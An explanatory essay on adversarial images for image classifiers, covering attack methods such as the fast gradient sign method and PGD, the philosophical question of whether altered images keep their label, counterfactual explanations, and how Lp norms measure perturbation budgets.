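# Whether adversarially altered images remain the same, and how the size of the alteration is measured

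## What an adversarial image is

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model mislabel it. The alteration is usually slight, often too slight for a person to see, yet it can change the model's answer from "panda" to "gibbon", in the best-known case. Researchers have worked on such images since 2013. Some worry that attackers might use them to get past a face-recognition system or confuse a system that reads road signs. Others care more about what the failures reveal about how trained models process pictures. Both groups call the model's new answer a mistake, which assumes that the altered picture still shows what the original showed. To keep this assumption true, researchers usually limit the size of the alteration.

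### From picture to label

A digital image is a grid of pixels, and an ordinary image file stores the brightness of each pixel in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. Before a model can work on a grey image, researchers must turn the grid into a list by reading it row by row. Many also divide each value by 255 so that it lies between 0 and 1. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue.

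Most of the experiments use three collections of images. MNIST consists of greyscale handwritten digits, 28 pixels by 28, so each image is a list of 784 numbers. The digits are close to pure black and white. CIFAR-10 consists of colour thumbnails, 32 pixels by 32 (3,072 numbers), in ten categories: airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, some of them obscure. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives the dhole, an Asian wild dog, as an example of a category that people are not necessarily good at recognising.

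A classifier assigns each such list one label from a fixed set. In a neural network, the last stage, the softmax, turns the network's raw scores into one probability per label. The label with the highest probability is the network's answer, and researchers call that probability its confidence. They train the network by adjusting its internal numbers, the parameters, to lower the loss, which is high when the correct label gets a low probability.

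An image is a list of numbers, so one can subtract the original image from the altered one, pixel by pixel. The difference is called the perturbation.

### Two papers of 2013

Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2013), approached the problem from computer security. Their main target was software that detects malicious PDF files, but they illustrated the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Using a simple classifier that told 3s from 7s, they altered a 3 step by step, each time in the direction that lowered the classifier's score for "3" fastest. They limited the total change to 5,000 grey levels, enough to turn about twenty of the 784 pixels from black to white. The classifier reliably labelled the altered digit a 7, though it looked only slightly like one. In a second version, they added a term that drew the search towards typical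 7s. The result looked like a mixture of the two digits, so it is not obvious that it is still a 3.

The other group found the same weakness in deep networks. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest perturbation that would make a network give an image a label they had chosen, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for the chosen label. This worked on every image they tried. They made AlexNet, a network for classifying ImageNet photographs, label a random selection of pictures "ostrich" with an average distortion of 0.0065 on the scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

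Their MNIST results show that a change fools the network because of its direction, and that its size alone explains little. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times as much, left the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

The paper by Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples", which Goodfellow, one of its authors, says he coined. He describes Szegedy's discovery and Biggio's as concurrent, because the paper by Biggio and colleagues came out earlier in 2013 but an e-mail from 2012 already mentions Szegedy's work.

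### The standard definition

Later work mostly relies on a definition with three conditions. In the notation of Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, F is the classifier, x the original image, c its correct label and x̂ the altered image. Then x̂ is an adversarial example if

1. F(x) = c, so the model classifies the original correctly;
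2. F(x̂) ≠ c, so the model gives the altered image a different label;
3. D(x, x̂) ≤ ε, so the distance between the two images is at most ε.

Borji (2022) points out in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* that papers often leave the first condition unstated. Without it, there would be nothing to attack. D is nearly always one of the Lp norms, a family of formulas that turn a perturbation into a single number. The most common choice, L∞, is the size of the largest change to any one value in the list. The limit ε is called the attacker's budget.

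Budgets differ considerably between datasets. Researchers still use small budgets when testing on CIFAR-10. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), for example, uses L∞ budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, the largest of which lets each colour value change by at most eight of its 255 steps. On MNIST, budgets of a quarter of the full range or more are common, and changes that large are plainly visible.

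### The panda and the one-step method

The search that Szegedy and colleagues ran was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here η is the perturbation, J the loss, θ the network's parameters, x the image and y its correct label. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if that value increased slightly. The attacker computes it with backpropagation, which is also used to train the network. The sign function keeps only the sign of each rate, and ε sets how far every value moves. The attacker adds η to the image and, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes, clips any value that falls outside the permitted range.

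The attack can discard the rates because an L∞ budget applies to each pixel value separately. Changing one value doesn't reduce how far the others can change, so the attacker gains by changing all of them as far as the budget allows, even those that matter little.

A figure in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* shows the demonstration that made the method famous. GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, labels a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The perturbation looks like coloured static to a person, and on its own the network labels it "nematode" with 8.2% confidence. Adding the perturbation to the photograph produces an image that still looks like the same panda, but the network labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

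The budget was 0.007, which, according to Goodfellow and colleagues, equals the smallest step of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts the pixel values to its own scale. Goodfellow writes in a later post, *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, that the change is too small to alter the 8-bit version of the published picture and exists only in the finer 32-bit numbers that went into the network. The two descriptions do not quite agree, since a change of one full step should show up in an 8-bit file. By either account, the perturbation is no larger than the smallest change an ordinary image file can store.

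Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of why so small a change matters starts from a model that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the image has n values, the weights have an average magnitude of m, and the attacker moves each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The sum then rises by ε·m·n. For a CIFAR-10 thumbnail, with n = 3,072 and illustrative figures of ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, the sum rises by about 3, whereas the same change to a single value would move it by 0.001. The largest change to any one value is 0.01 in both cases. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that designers build them to behave almost linearly because this makes them easier to train. The success of an attack method that assumes linearity is decent evidence that the networks do behave this way.

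At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A similar network on CIFAR-10 misclassified 87.15% at ε = 0.1, on images with rescaled values. For ImageNet, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, gives error rates of 63–69% for the one-step attack on networks of that period.

Stronger attacks repeat the step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and, whenever one puts the image outside the budget, moves the image back to the nearest permitted point. In the 2026 tests on CIFAR-10, the attack started from a random point and took ten steps, each a quarter of the budget.

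### Adversarial training and certification

The obvious remedy is to train the model on attacked images with their original labels. Goodfellow and colleagues gave ordinary and attacked digits equal weight in training, and generated new attacks as the network changed. The error rate on one-step attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network's average confidence in its remaining errors was 81.4%. Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), framed this adversarial training as a contest between an inner search and an outer training process. The inner search, for which they used PGD, looks for the perturbation of allowed size that raises the loss most, and the outer training adjusts the network to minimize that loss. Five years later Borji still judged adversarial training and its variants the most effective defence, though they require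 extra computation and reduce accuracy somewhat on unaltered images.

In this literature, a model is robust if it keeps its answer under every perturbation within a stated budget. A failed attack cannot establish this, because it may have missed a perturbation that would change the answer. Certification instead uses a mathematical proof that covers every permitted perturbation. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) discusses an MNIST model with a certified accuracy of 87% at an L∞ budget of 0.4. This means that for 87% of the test digits, the model is guaranteed to give the label in the data set as long as no pixel value changes by more than 0.4.

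That guarantee concerns the label of the original digit. The proof does not establish whether that label is still correct after every pixel's value has changed by up to 40% of the range.

### Where the true label comes from

Tramèr and colleagues introduce a labelling oracle, an idealised judge who assigns any possible image its true label, or puts it in a "garbage class" if it shows nothing that the labels cover. For a digit task, the oracle stands for people who look at the image and name the digit. With such an oracle, one could define an adversarial example most broadly as any input that someone has made so that the model's answer differs from the oracle's. This definition requires no original image and no limit on distance from it. Borji prefers a narrower definition, also without a distance limit, in which the oracle gives the original and altered images the same label but the model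 gets the altered one wrong.

These definitions are hard to apply in practice, because an attack program tries thousands of images and nobody can show each of them to a panel of people. Researchers therefore give the altered image the label of its original. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial training as using a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points". In the 2018 lecture Goodfellow calls this arrangement a toy game, useful for basic research. In his view, the budget marks out the region in which copying the label is safe, and it should be as large as possible without changing the class. It has little to do with hiding the attack from people. Sharif and colleagues take the more common view that adversarial examples are dangerous because people do not notice them, and that the budget is there to keep the alteration imperceptible. A budget chosen for one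 of these purposes may not serve the other.

Goodfellow and colleagues justify giving an altered image the original's label in two ways, depending on the size of the change. For very small budgets, they argue that an 8-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so no sensible classifier should respond to a change below that threshold. This argument does not cover their own MNIST budget of 0.25, which is more than sixty times as large. For MNIST, they argue instead that the digits are nearly pure ink and blank paper and that people read the altered ones without difficulty. They support the claim about human readers with a footnote. Szegedy and colleagues are no more exact. They first state that a small perturbation "cannot change the object category of an image", but some pages later write only that imperceptibly tiny ones "do not normally" do so.

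The three conditions in the standard definition cover the correct label of the original, two answers from the model and a distance. None refers to the oracle or to what the altered image shows. Suppose an attacker alters a 3, within the budget, until people read it as a 5, as Tramèr and colleagues did by changing 20 pixels. If the model's answer also changes from "3" to "5", all three conditions hold and the image counts as a successful attack, although the model has classified the digit correctly. If the model still answers "3", it is wrong but counts as having resisted the attack. To tell whether the model is wrong, someone has to look at the altered image and decide what it shows.

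## Four senses in which an altered image can be the same

People can mean different things when they call an altered image "the same" as its original. Sharif and colleagues note that two images may count as similar because both contain the colour blue, or because nobody can tell them apart. They believe that researchers on adversarial images mostly mean visual similarity without saying so. This section separates four senses, because an altered image can remain the same in one sense but not in another.

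Two images are identical if they have the same value at every pixel. A computer can check this without human help. An adversarial image always fails the check, because a classifier gives the same output whenever it receives the same pixel values.

Two images are indistinguishable if an observer cannot tell them apart under stated viewing conditions. The definition includes the conditions because someone who flips back and forth between two images may notice a difference that she would miss if she saw them a minute apart. Researchers can fix the conditions with an ABX test, in which a person sees image A, image B and then one of the two again, and has to say which it was.

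Two images have the same subject if they show the same particular thing, such as the same panda. They have the same category if they show things of the same kind, so photographs of two different pandas share a category but not a subject.

The panda picture that GoogLeNet labelled "gibbon" is the same as the original in every sense except exact identity. A photograph turned by a few degrees is the same in fewer senses. Sharif and colleagues reprint two CIFAR-10 thumbnails that other researchers had slightly turned and shifted, causing a network to label the dog a cat and the horse a truck. In each thumbnail, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, and at least one had changed by 87% of the full range. Anyone who compares the two versions of the dog picture can see the shift, but both plainly show the same dog.

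When a face is edited into another person's, the image's subject changes but its category stays the same. Sharif and colleagues made such an image by swapping the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig. The result still shows a person, so its correct label is unchanged for a classifier that has one label for all people. The correct label does change for a face-recognition system, which uses people's names as labels.

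A few strokes can change a digit's category. A member of Sharif's team edited MNIST digits by hand, changing an average of 4.48% of the pixels, or about 35 of 784. Hardly anyone who saw the edited images read them as the original digits, although most of the original ink was still in place.

### The argument from imperceptibility

Researchers who call the model's answer to an adversarial image a mistake usually rely on an argument that they do not write out. For the panda, it would go like this:

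1. People cannot tell the altered image from the original.
2. If people cannot tell two images apart, the two show things of the same category.
3. The original shows a panda.
4. The model labels the altered image "gibbon".
5. Therefore the model's answer is wrong.

The third premise comes from the data set and the fourth from the model's output. The first is a claim about observers, and only experiments with observers can settle it. In practice, researchers often limit the size of the perturbation instead of running such experiments. Sharif and colleagues describe defences whose designers assume that two inputs closer than some threshold belong to the same class.

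The argument has nothing to offer when the change is visible, as it is at the usual MNIST budgets.

The second premise is false as a general rule about all pairs of images. It gets the least attention, perhaps because it seems obvious.

### Chains of unnoticeable steps

A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. Unlike "is as tall as", "looks the same as" apparently isn't transitive. Chuard and Corry, in *Looks Non-transitive!*, give the example of someone choosing beige paint for a kitchen. One colour chip looks the same as a second, and the second looks the same as a third, but the first and third look different. Most philosophers have accepted that looking the same isn't transitive at least since Nelson Goodman's *The Structure of Appearance* (1951).

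De Clercq and Horsten (2004), in *Perceptual Indiscriminability*, give a short proof that indistinguishability is not transitive, in defence of an earlier proof by Crispin Wright. They consider a quantity that varies continuously, such as brightness, and an observer whose powers of discrimination are finite. She can tell some values a and b apart, but there is an amount d such that she cannot tell apart any two values that differ by less than d. A chain of values r₀, r₁, …, rₙ can therefore start at a, end at b and rise by less than d at each step. She cannot tell any value in the chain from the next one. If indistinguishability were transitive, she could not tell a from b either, but she can.

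De Clercq and Horsten complete the proof by induction on the length of the chain. One can also find the break directly. If rₖ is the first value along the chain that she can tell from a, then she cannot tell a from the value just before rₖ, or that value from rₖ.

The result is less strange if we treat telling things apart as a kind of knowledge, as Williamson (1990) does in *Identity and Discrimination*. Two things are then indiscriminable for someone who is in no position to know that they are distinct. She may be in no position to know that A differs from B, or that B differs from C, and still know that A differs from C. On this view, a failure to tell two images apart is a gap in what the observer knows and is not itself evidence that the images agree in everything that matters.

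These philosophers write about colour patches and clock hands, so applying their argument to photographs is an inference from it. One can blend a CIFAR-10 image of a cat into one of a dog in 255 equal steps. Pixel values in the two images differ by at most 255, so each step changes any value by at most one brightness level. We can safely assume that nobody would notice a single step. Yet the first image shows a cat and the last a dog, with something like a double exposure in between.

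If indistinguishable images always shared a category, the second image in the chain would have to show a cat because the first does, the third because the second does, and so on up to the photograph of the dog. Sharing a category is transitive, at least where every image has exactly one, but indistinguishability is not. Carrara and Gaio's *Towards a Formal Account of Identity Criteria* discusses the general problem that a criterion of identity ought to be transitive, because identity is, but some of the criteria people use are not.

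Larger steps make the chain shorter. With a budget of 8/255, the largest in the 2026 CIFAR-10 tests, an attacker who could apply the full budget again to each altered image could turn any picture into any other in 32 steps.

Fara (2001), in *Phenomenal Continua and the Sorites*, argues that looking the same is transitive after all, because otherwise we would have to give up the truism that if two things look the same and one looks red, so does the other. An apparent counterexample is the hour hand of a clock, which seems to stand still for any twenty seconds but has visibly moved after an hour. Fara prefers to explain this by saying that the hand's apparent position changes all the time and we fail to notice. De Clercq and Horsten find this absurd, since it would mean that we have no direct access to whether two things look the same to us.

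Chuard and Corry think she could have saved the truism without giving up non-transitivity. Suppose patches 5 and 6 look the same and so do 6 and 7, while 5 and 7 look different. All three may still look red, so the truism holds for every pair. Other critics object that how a patch looks depends on what surrounds it. *A Note on the Phenomenal Sorites* (2012) replies that a modified version of non-transitivity remains once one allows for context.

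The dispute makes little difference for adversarial images. Fara's claim is about how things look, whereas experiments on altered images test whether people can tell the images apart. In her own account of the clock, many unnoticed changes add up to a noticed one, which is all the chain from cat to dog requires.

### Clear cases and borderline cases

A defender of the second premise could reply that the chain argument proves too much, because it has the same form as an ancient puzzle called the sorites, or paradox of the heap. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997, revised 2025), the puzzle starts with one grain of wheat, which does not make a heap. If one grain doesn't, two don't, and if two don't, three don't, and so on, until it seems that a million grains don't either. Similar arguments work for "bald", "tall" and "blue". People still believe that there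 are heaps, and most philosophers who work on vagueness think the argument contains a mistake.

They disagree about where it lies. Williamson and others hold that "heap" has a sharp boundary whose position we cannot know, so one of the steps is false. On most other views, "heap" has borderline cases, in which it neither definitely applies nor definitely fails to apply, and at least one step is less than fully true. On either account, the second premise does not hold for all pairs of images. But both accounts suggest that it fails only among borderline cases, such as the double exposures between the cat and the dog. An attacker normally starts from a photograph that clearly shows a cat and takes one step.

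Williamson's theory also contains a principle that fits this single step. If two things differ only slightly in the relevant respect, and someone knows that the first is blue, then the second is blue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a margin-for-error principle, since it confines knowledge to clear cases. Applied to pictures, it would mean that if people know an image shows a cat, any image very close to it also shows a cat. The principle does not carry the label down the chain, because it establishes that the second image shows a cat but not that anyone knows this, which the next application would require.

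If the true label is whatever people say when they look, there is a simpler reason to trust the single step. Suppose 95% of viewers call the original a cat, but only half call the altered image one. Viewers' answers would then reveal something about which image they had seen, so they could tell the two apart, at least statistically. Indistinguishable images must therefore get nearly the same spread of answers, provided that people label them under the same conditions in which they fail to tell them apart. Along the chain from cat to dog, the share of "cat" answers could still fall from 100% to zero, by an average of 0.4 percentage points per step, but one drop of that size would not change the label of a clear case.

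This defence works only for categories that people assign by looking. If we sorted images by whether their pixel values add up to an even or an odd number, raising one value by one brightness step would be invisible but would always move the image to the other group, and no image would be a borderline case. Nobody trains a classifier for that task, but an invisible difference might also matter when a doctor labels a scan from a later biopsy, because the label doesn't depend only on how the scan looks.

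So if the label depends on what people see, the second premise holds for a single unnoticeable change to an image that clearly fits its label. Researchers need another justification for copying a label after a visible change, or from a training image whose label was already doubtful.

### What a picture is a picture of

The argument from imperceptibility concerns categories. For face recognition, the question is whether the picture still shows the same person. Philosophers of depiction disagree about what makes a picture show one person and not another. On causal accounts, a photograph shows whatever was in front of the camera, because light from it produced the image. On recognition accounts, a picture shows what viewers can recognise in it.

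Causal and recognition accounts have different implications for photographs of identical twins. If a photographer took a picture of each twin in the same pose and light, the two files could in principle match pixel for pixel. They would still show different people on a causal account, so even identical files may not have the same subject. On a recognition account, neither file could be a picture of only the first twin.

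Philosophers developed these accounts for pictures in general, so applying them to adversarial images takes some further reasoning. An attacker adds the perturbation after the photograph is taken, so on a causal account the altered picture still shows the panda that was photographed. It also does on a recognition account, because viewers recognise the panda as easily as before. But if someone adds so much noise that nobody can make out the panda, the picture still shows it on a simple causal account and no longer does on a recognition account. The swapped face is a harder case because light from both actors went into the picture. On a causal account, part of the picture shows one actor and part shows the other. On a recognition account, it shows whichever actor viewers recognise, presumably the one whose face it is.

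The two usual ways of labelling an altered image differ in a similar way. One is to copy the original's label, so that the label depends on where the image came from, as on a causal account. The other is to use a labelling oracle, which labels the image by what people see in it and is closer to a recognition account. If someone redraws a 3 until everyone reads it as a 5, the copied label is still "3", but the oracle's label is "5".

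The oracle's answer seems better for judging a classifier, because a classifier receives pixel values but no record of how they were produced. If labels depended on an image's origin, two identical files with different histories could need different labels, and no classifier could get both right.

### Adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations

Researchers who try to explain models' decisions also alter inputs until the answer changes, but for them the new answer can be correct, as when a model reads the redrawn 3 as a 5. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have led to a different decision. In the standard example, from a paper by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, a bank refused you a loan because your income was £30,000, and you would have got the loan with an income of £45,000.

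To find such a change, one looks for the nearest input x′ that gets the desired answer y′. Because this is hard to solve exactly, researchers usually minimise a sum instead:

d(x, x′) + λ · d′(f(x′), y′)

Here d is the distance between the original input x and the new one, f is the model, d′ measures how far its output is from the desired answer, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Szegedy and colleagues minimised a sum of the same kind to find adversarial examples. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular counterfactual and adversarial methods are equivalent, and derives upper limits on the distance between their solutions. Wachter and her co-authors call an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name", and Elliott, Law and Russell take much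 the same view in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*.

If the computation is the same, it is odd that one result explains a decision and the other looks like a malfunction. Wachter and her co-authors attribute this partly to the choice of distance, since attackers tend to spread small changes over many pixels, whereas a useful explanation mentions only a few features. They also argue that adversarial images are not "possible worlds", meaning roughly that they would not occur in reality. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, accept neither reason. Some attacks change a single pixel and still explain nothing. Others fool the model even after someone has printed the image and photographed it with a poor camera, so adversarial images can occur in reality. Browne and Swift attribute the difference to meaning, since income means something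 to the applicant and the redness of one pixel does not. The computation is the same for pixel values as for meaningful features.

This explains why the loan example is helpful and the panda isn't, but it does not make a good definition. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) gives counterexamples. A loan applicant who gets her money by claiming to own two more pets than she does has attacked the model through a meaningful feature. Conversely, several groups have produced what look like meaningful counterfactuals for images.

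He argues instead that an adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual need not be. If a classifier is right about every image that has a correct label, one can still start from a 3 and search for the nearest image that it calls a 9. The result will be a 9 that looks rather like the 3. This image is a counterfactual, but the classifier has labelled it correctly. Since a perfect classifier has counterfactuals and no adversarial examples, the two cannot be the same.

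A smaller difference, according to Freiesleben, is that a counterfactual has to be the closest input with a different outcome, while an adversarial example only has to lie within some distance ε. If the search for a counterfactual returned a close but not closest input that needlessly changed the applicant's gender as well as her income, she would wrongly conclude that her gender had counted against her. An attacker can tolerate unnecessary changes and may even prefer to go further than needed, because examples well beyond the model's decision boundary are more likely to fool other models too.

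*Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review, distinguishes adversarial examples from counterfactuals by their aims. Attackers often want a confident misclassification and rarely care whether the changed input is realistic or whether a person could act on it. Freiesleben agrees that the aims usually differ but denies that they can define the terms. Someone might want a counterfactual in order to trick a bank, and an attacker may want a realistic input because it attracts less notice.

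Misclassification is the better test, but it requires Freiesleben to define a true label, the one an input objectively ought to have. He notes that expert human judgement often supplies this label, so his definition includes the human judgement that the standard one leaves out. Some inputs have no true label, because experts disagree or because the input is too unrealistic, and by his definition these cannot be adversarial. The definition correctly excludes the redrawn 3 from adversarial examples if the model answers "5".

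According to Freiesleben, the same search so often produces mistakes on images because training images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, and those of different classes lie far apart in it. The nearest input with a different answer is therefore probably one the model was not trained on, and the model is unreliable on such inputs. Even so, the image is often quite realistic. The result can also depend on how the search is done. When Elliott and colleagues added a penalty for changing the responses of the network's intermediate layers, the perturbations were still imperceptible, but they were concentrated on the object, such as a butterfly among flowers, and left the background largely unchanged.

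### When function decides

Malware differs from images because people do not decide what a program is by looking at it. An attacker who disguises a malicious PDF file, as Biggio and colleagues did, wants the detector to label it harmless, but the file must still do its damage when someone opens it. If the alteration stops the file from doing damage, the detector is right to label it harmless.

An altered program has to keep the same function. An analyst can run the original and the altered program on an isolated computer and check, for example, whether both encrypt the user's files. This requires no theory of depiction or panel of viewers. The test is imperfect because a program may behave well on the test machine and badly elsewhere, and one that now encrypts only half the files would be a borderline case. Still, the analyst can observe the program's behavior as well as the file, whereas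 judging an altered picture of a cat usually depends only on the picture and the people who look at it.

The size of an alteration is a poor guide to whether a program still works as it did. Changing one byte can stop the program from starting, while adding a megabyte of padding that never runs does not change its behaviour.

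## How the size of a change is measured

For images, researchers nearly always measure the size of an alteration with an Lp norm. They start from the perturbation, written as a list v = (v₁, v₂, …, v_d) with one entry for each of the image's d values (3,072 for a CIFAR-10 thumbnail). For any positive number p, the formula is

‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + |v₂|ᵖ + … + |v_d|ᵖ)^(1/p)

The size of an alteration is the p-th root of the sum of the individual changes, each taken as an absolute value and raised to the power p. The larger p is, the more the biggest changes dominate the total.

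### What each norm measures

With p = 1, the formula gives the L1 norm, which is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. With p = 2, it gives L2, the straight-line distance in d dimensions. As p grows without limit, the formula approaches L∞, which is the size of the largest single change. L0 is the number of values that changed.

Suppose only two values in an image change, one by 3 brightness steps and the other by 4. Then L0 is 2, L1 is 7 and L2 is √(9 + 16) = 5. At p = 10 the formula gives 4.02, already close to the L∞ norm of 4.

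All of these measures except L0 depend on the scale of the pixel values. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) uses a scale from 0 to 1, so turning a black pixel white in a grey image has an L2 norm of 1 rather than 255. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry and colleagues) gives its CIFAR-10 budget as 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which other papers write as 8/255 or 0.031. Some papers also divide the sum of squares by d before taking the root, which gives a typical change per value. The distortion of 0.0065 that Szegedy and colleagues reported for AlexNet is an average of this kind. It corresponds to an L2 norm of about 2.5 on an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

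### Why L0 is a norm only by custom

A measure of size is a norm if it meets three conditions. Only a list of zeros may have size zero. Doubling every entry must double the size, and likewise for any other factor. And the size of the sum of two lists must not exceed the sum of their sizes.

L0 fails the condition about doubling. If an attacker darkens three values by 10 steps each and then increases the change to 20 steps each, L1, L2 and L∞ all double, but L0 stays at 3. L0 meets the other two conditions, so it works as a distance between images, but it counts a change of a single brightness step as much as a change from black to white. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, object that nobody can see such tiny changes. They prefer measures that account for how the total change is distributed.

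L0 is also ambiguous for colour images, because each pixel has three values. Carlini and Wagner count the pixels in which any of the three colours differs. Sharif and colleagues also describe L0 as a number of pixels, but the maximum they give for a CIFAR-10 thumbnail is 3,072, which is the number of values. The thumbnail has only 1,024 pixels. If all three colours change in every altered pixel, an L0 limit of 30 could mean 30 pixels in one paper and 10 in another.

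### How one norm limits another

If we know a perturbation's size in one norm, we know something about its size in the others. For any perturbation of d values,

‖v‖∞ ≤ ‖v‖₂ ≤ ‖v‖₁

‖v‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖v‖∞

‖v‖₁ ≤ √d · ‖v‖₂ ≤ d · ‖v‖∞

The three norms in the first line are equal when only one value changes. The limits in the other two lines are exact when every value changes by the same amount. If only s values change, s can replace d.

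These limits are loose for images because d is large. For a CIFAR-10 thumbnail, √d is about 55.4. If a proof shows that a model's answer stays the same under every change with an L2 norm of up to 0.5, it also covers every change with an L∞ norm of up to 0.5/55.4, which is 2.3 brightness steps. In the other direction, a proof for L∞ changes of up to 8/255 covers L2 changes only up to 8/255, because an attacker could put all of a larger L2 change into a single value.

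### The shape of the permitted changes

Mathematicians use the word "ball" for the set of all changes with a norm of at most ε, whatever the set's shape. The shapes are easiest to picture for an image with only two values, with the change to one value drawn along the horizontal axis and the change to the other along the vertical.

With two values, the L2 ball is a disc. The L∞ ball is a square with its sides parallel to the axes, because each value may change by up to ε regardless of the other. The L1 ball is a square with its corners on the axes, where only one value changes. The changes with an L0 of at most 1 lie along the two axes, forming a cross that ends only where a value reaches black or white. With three values, the L1 ball is an octahedron, the L2 ball a solid sphere and the L∞ ball a cube. For the same ε, the L1 ball always lies inside the L2 ball, and the L2 ball inside the L∞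 ball.

For a thumbnail, the L∞ ball has 2³⁰⁷² corners, one for each way of moving every value up or down by the full ε. The L1 ball has only 6,144, two for each value. For a linear model, the most damaging change under either norm is at a corner. The L∞ corner changes every value by ε, as in the one-step attack on the panda, while the L1 corner puts the whole budget into the value that matters most. The most damaging L2 change alters each value in proportion to its influence. Real networks are not linear, but the tendency remains. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) describes the changes as sparse for L0 attacks and increasingly dense for L1, L2 and L∞ attacks, in that order.

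The range of values in an image limits how far an L1 attack can concentrate its change. On a scale from 0 to 1, no value can change by more than 1, so an attacker who uses up an L1 budget of 12 has to change at least 12 values.

### Two changes with almost the same L2 norm

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 values between 0 and 1. One possible change moves every value up or down by 8/255, or about 0.031. Another turns one black pixel white, so three values go from 0 to 1 and the rest stay the same.

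*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) points out that when s values all change by the same amount a, the Lp formula simplifies to a · s^(1/p). For the change to the whole image, a is 8/255 and s is 3,072, and for the white pixel, a is 1 and s is 3.

| Norm | Every value moved by 8/255 | One black pixel turned white |
|---|---|---|
| L0, counting values | 3,072 | 3 |
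| L0, counting pixels | 1,024 | 1 |
| L1 | 96.4 | 3 |
| L2 | 1.74 | 1.73 |
| L∞ | 0.031 | 1 |

The L2 norms are nearly equal because squaring makes small changes much smaller. The square of 8/255 is about 0.00098, and 3,072 of these squares add up to 3.02, compared with exactly 3 for the white pixel. The change to the whole image is 32 times as large as the white pixel in L1 and 1/32 as large in L∞. It is the larger of the two for any p below about 2 and the smaller for any p above that.

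Whether a change is within budget therefore depends on the norm. An L∞ budget of 8/255 permits the change to the whole image but not the white pixel. An L1 budget of 12 permits the white pixel but not the change to the whole image, and an L2 budget of 0.5 permits neither.

Two changes of equal size in one norm can also look very different. With an L1 budget of 4, an attacker can change four values across the full range or 1,020 values by one brightness step each. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the L1 budget fixed and added a cap on the change to any single value. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 4, one attack fooled an ordinary network on 96.0% of the images without a cap and 92.7% with a cap of 16/255. Across 18 combinations of attack, model and image collection, caps of 32/255 or lower preserved a median of 97% of the attacks'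 success while the median size of the largest change fell by 80%, so the large changes were mostly unnecessary.

### Budgets in common use

Some budgets go back to the early papers. Biggio and colleagues allowed a total change of 5,000 grey levels on an MNIST digit, which is an L1 budget of 19.6 when pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1. Goodfellow and colleagues used an L∞ budget of 0.25 on MNIST in 2014, and Madry and colleagues used 0.3 in 2017, along with 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Madry's group wanted the permitted changes to capture perceptual similarity, but they did not test either budget on viewers. They described the L∞ ball as a "natural notion" that others had recently studied.

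An L∞ budget above 0.5 is certainly too large. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so none is more than 0.5 from the middle of the range, and an attacker with that budget can turn every image into the same uniform grey. One group reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. No classifier can identify a digit from a blank grey square, so the attack must have been weak, and the group had in fact used only the one-step method.

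A public leaderboard made the budgets for colour images standard. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) rank models by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after an attacker alters them within a stated budget. They adopted thresholds "established in the literature" and assumed, without checking, that an image's true label stays the same after any change within the budget.

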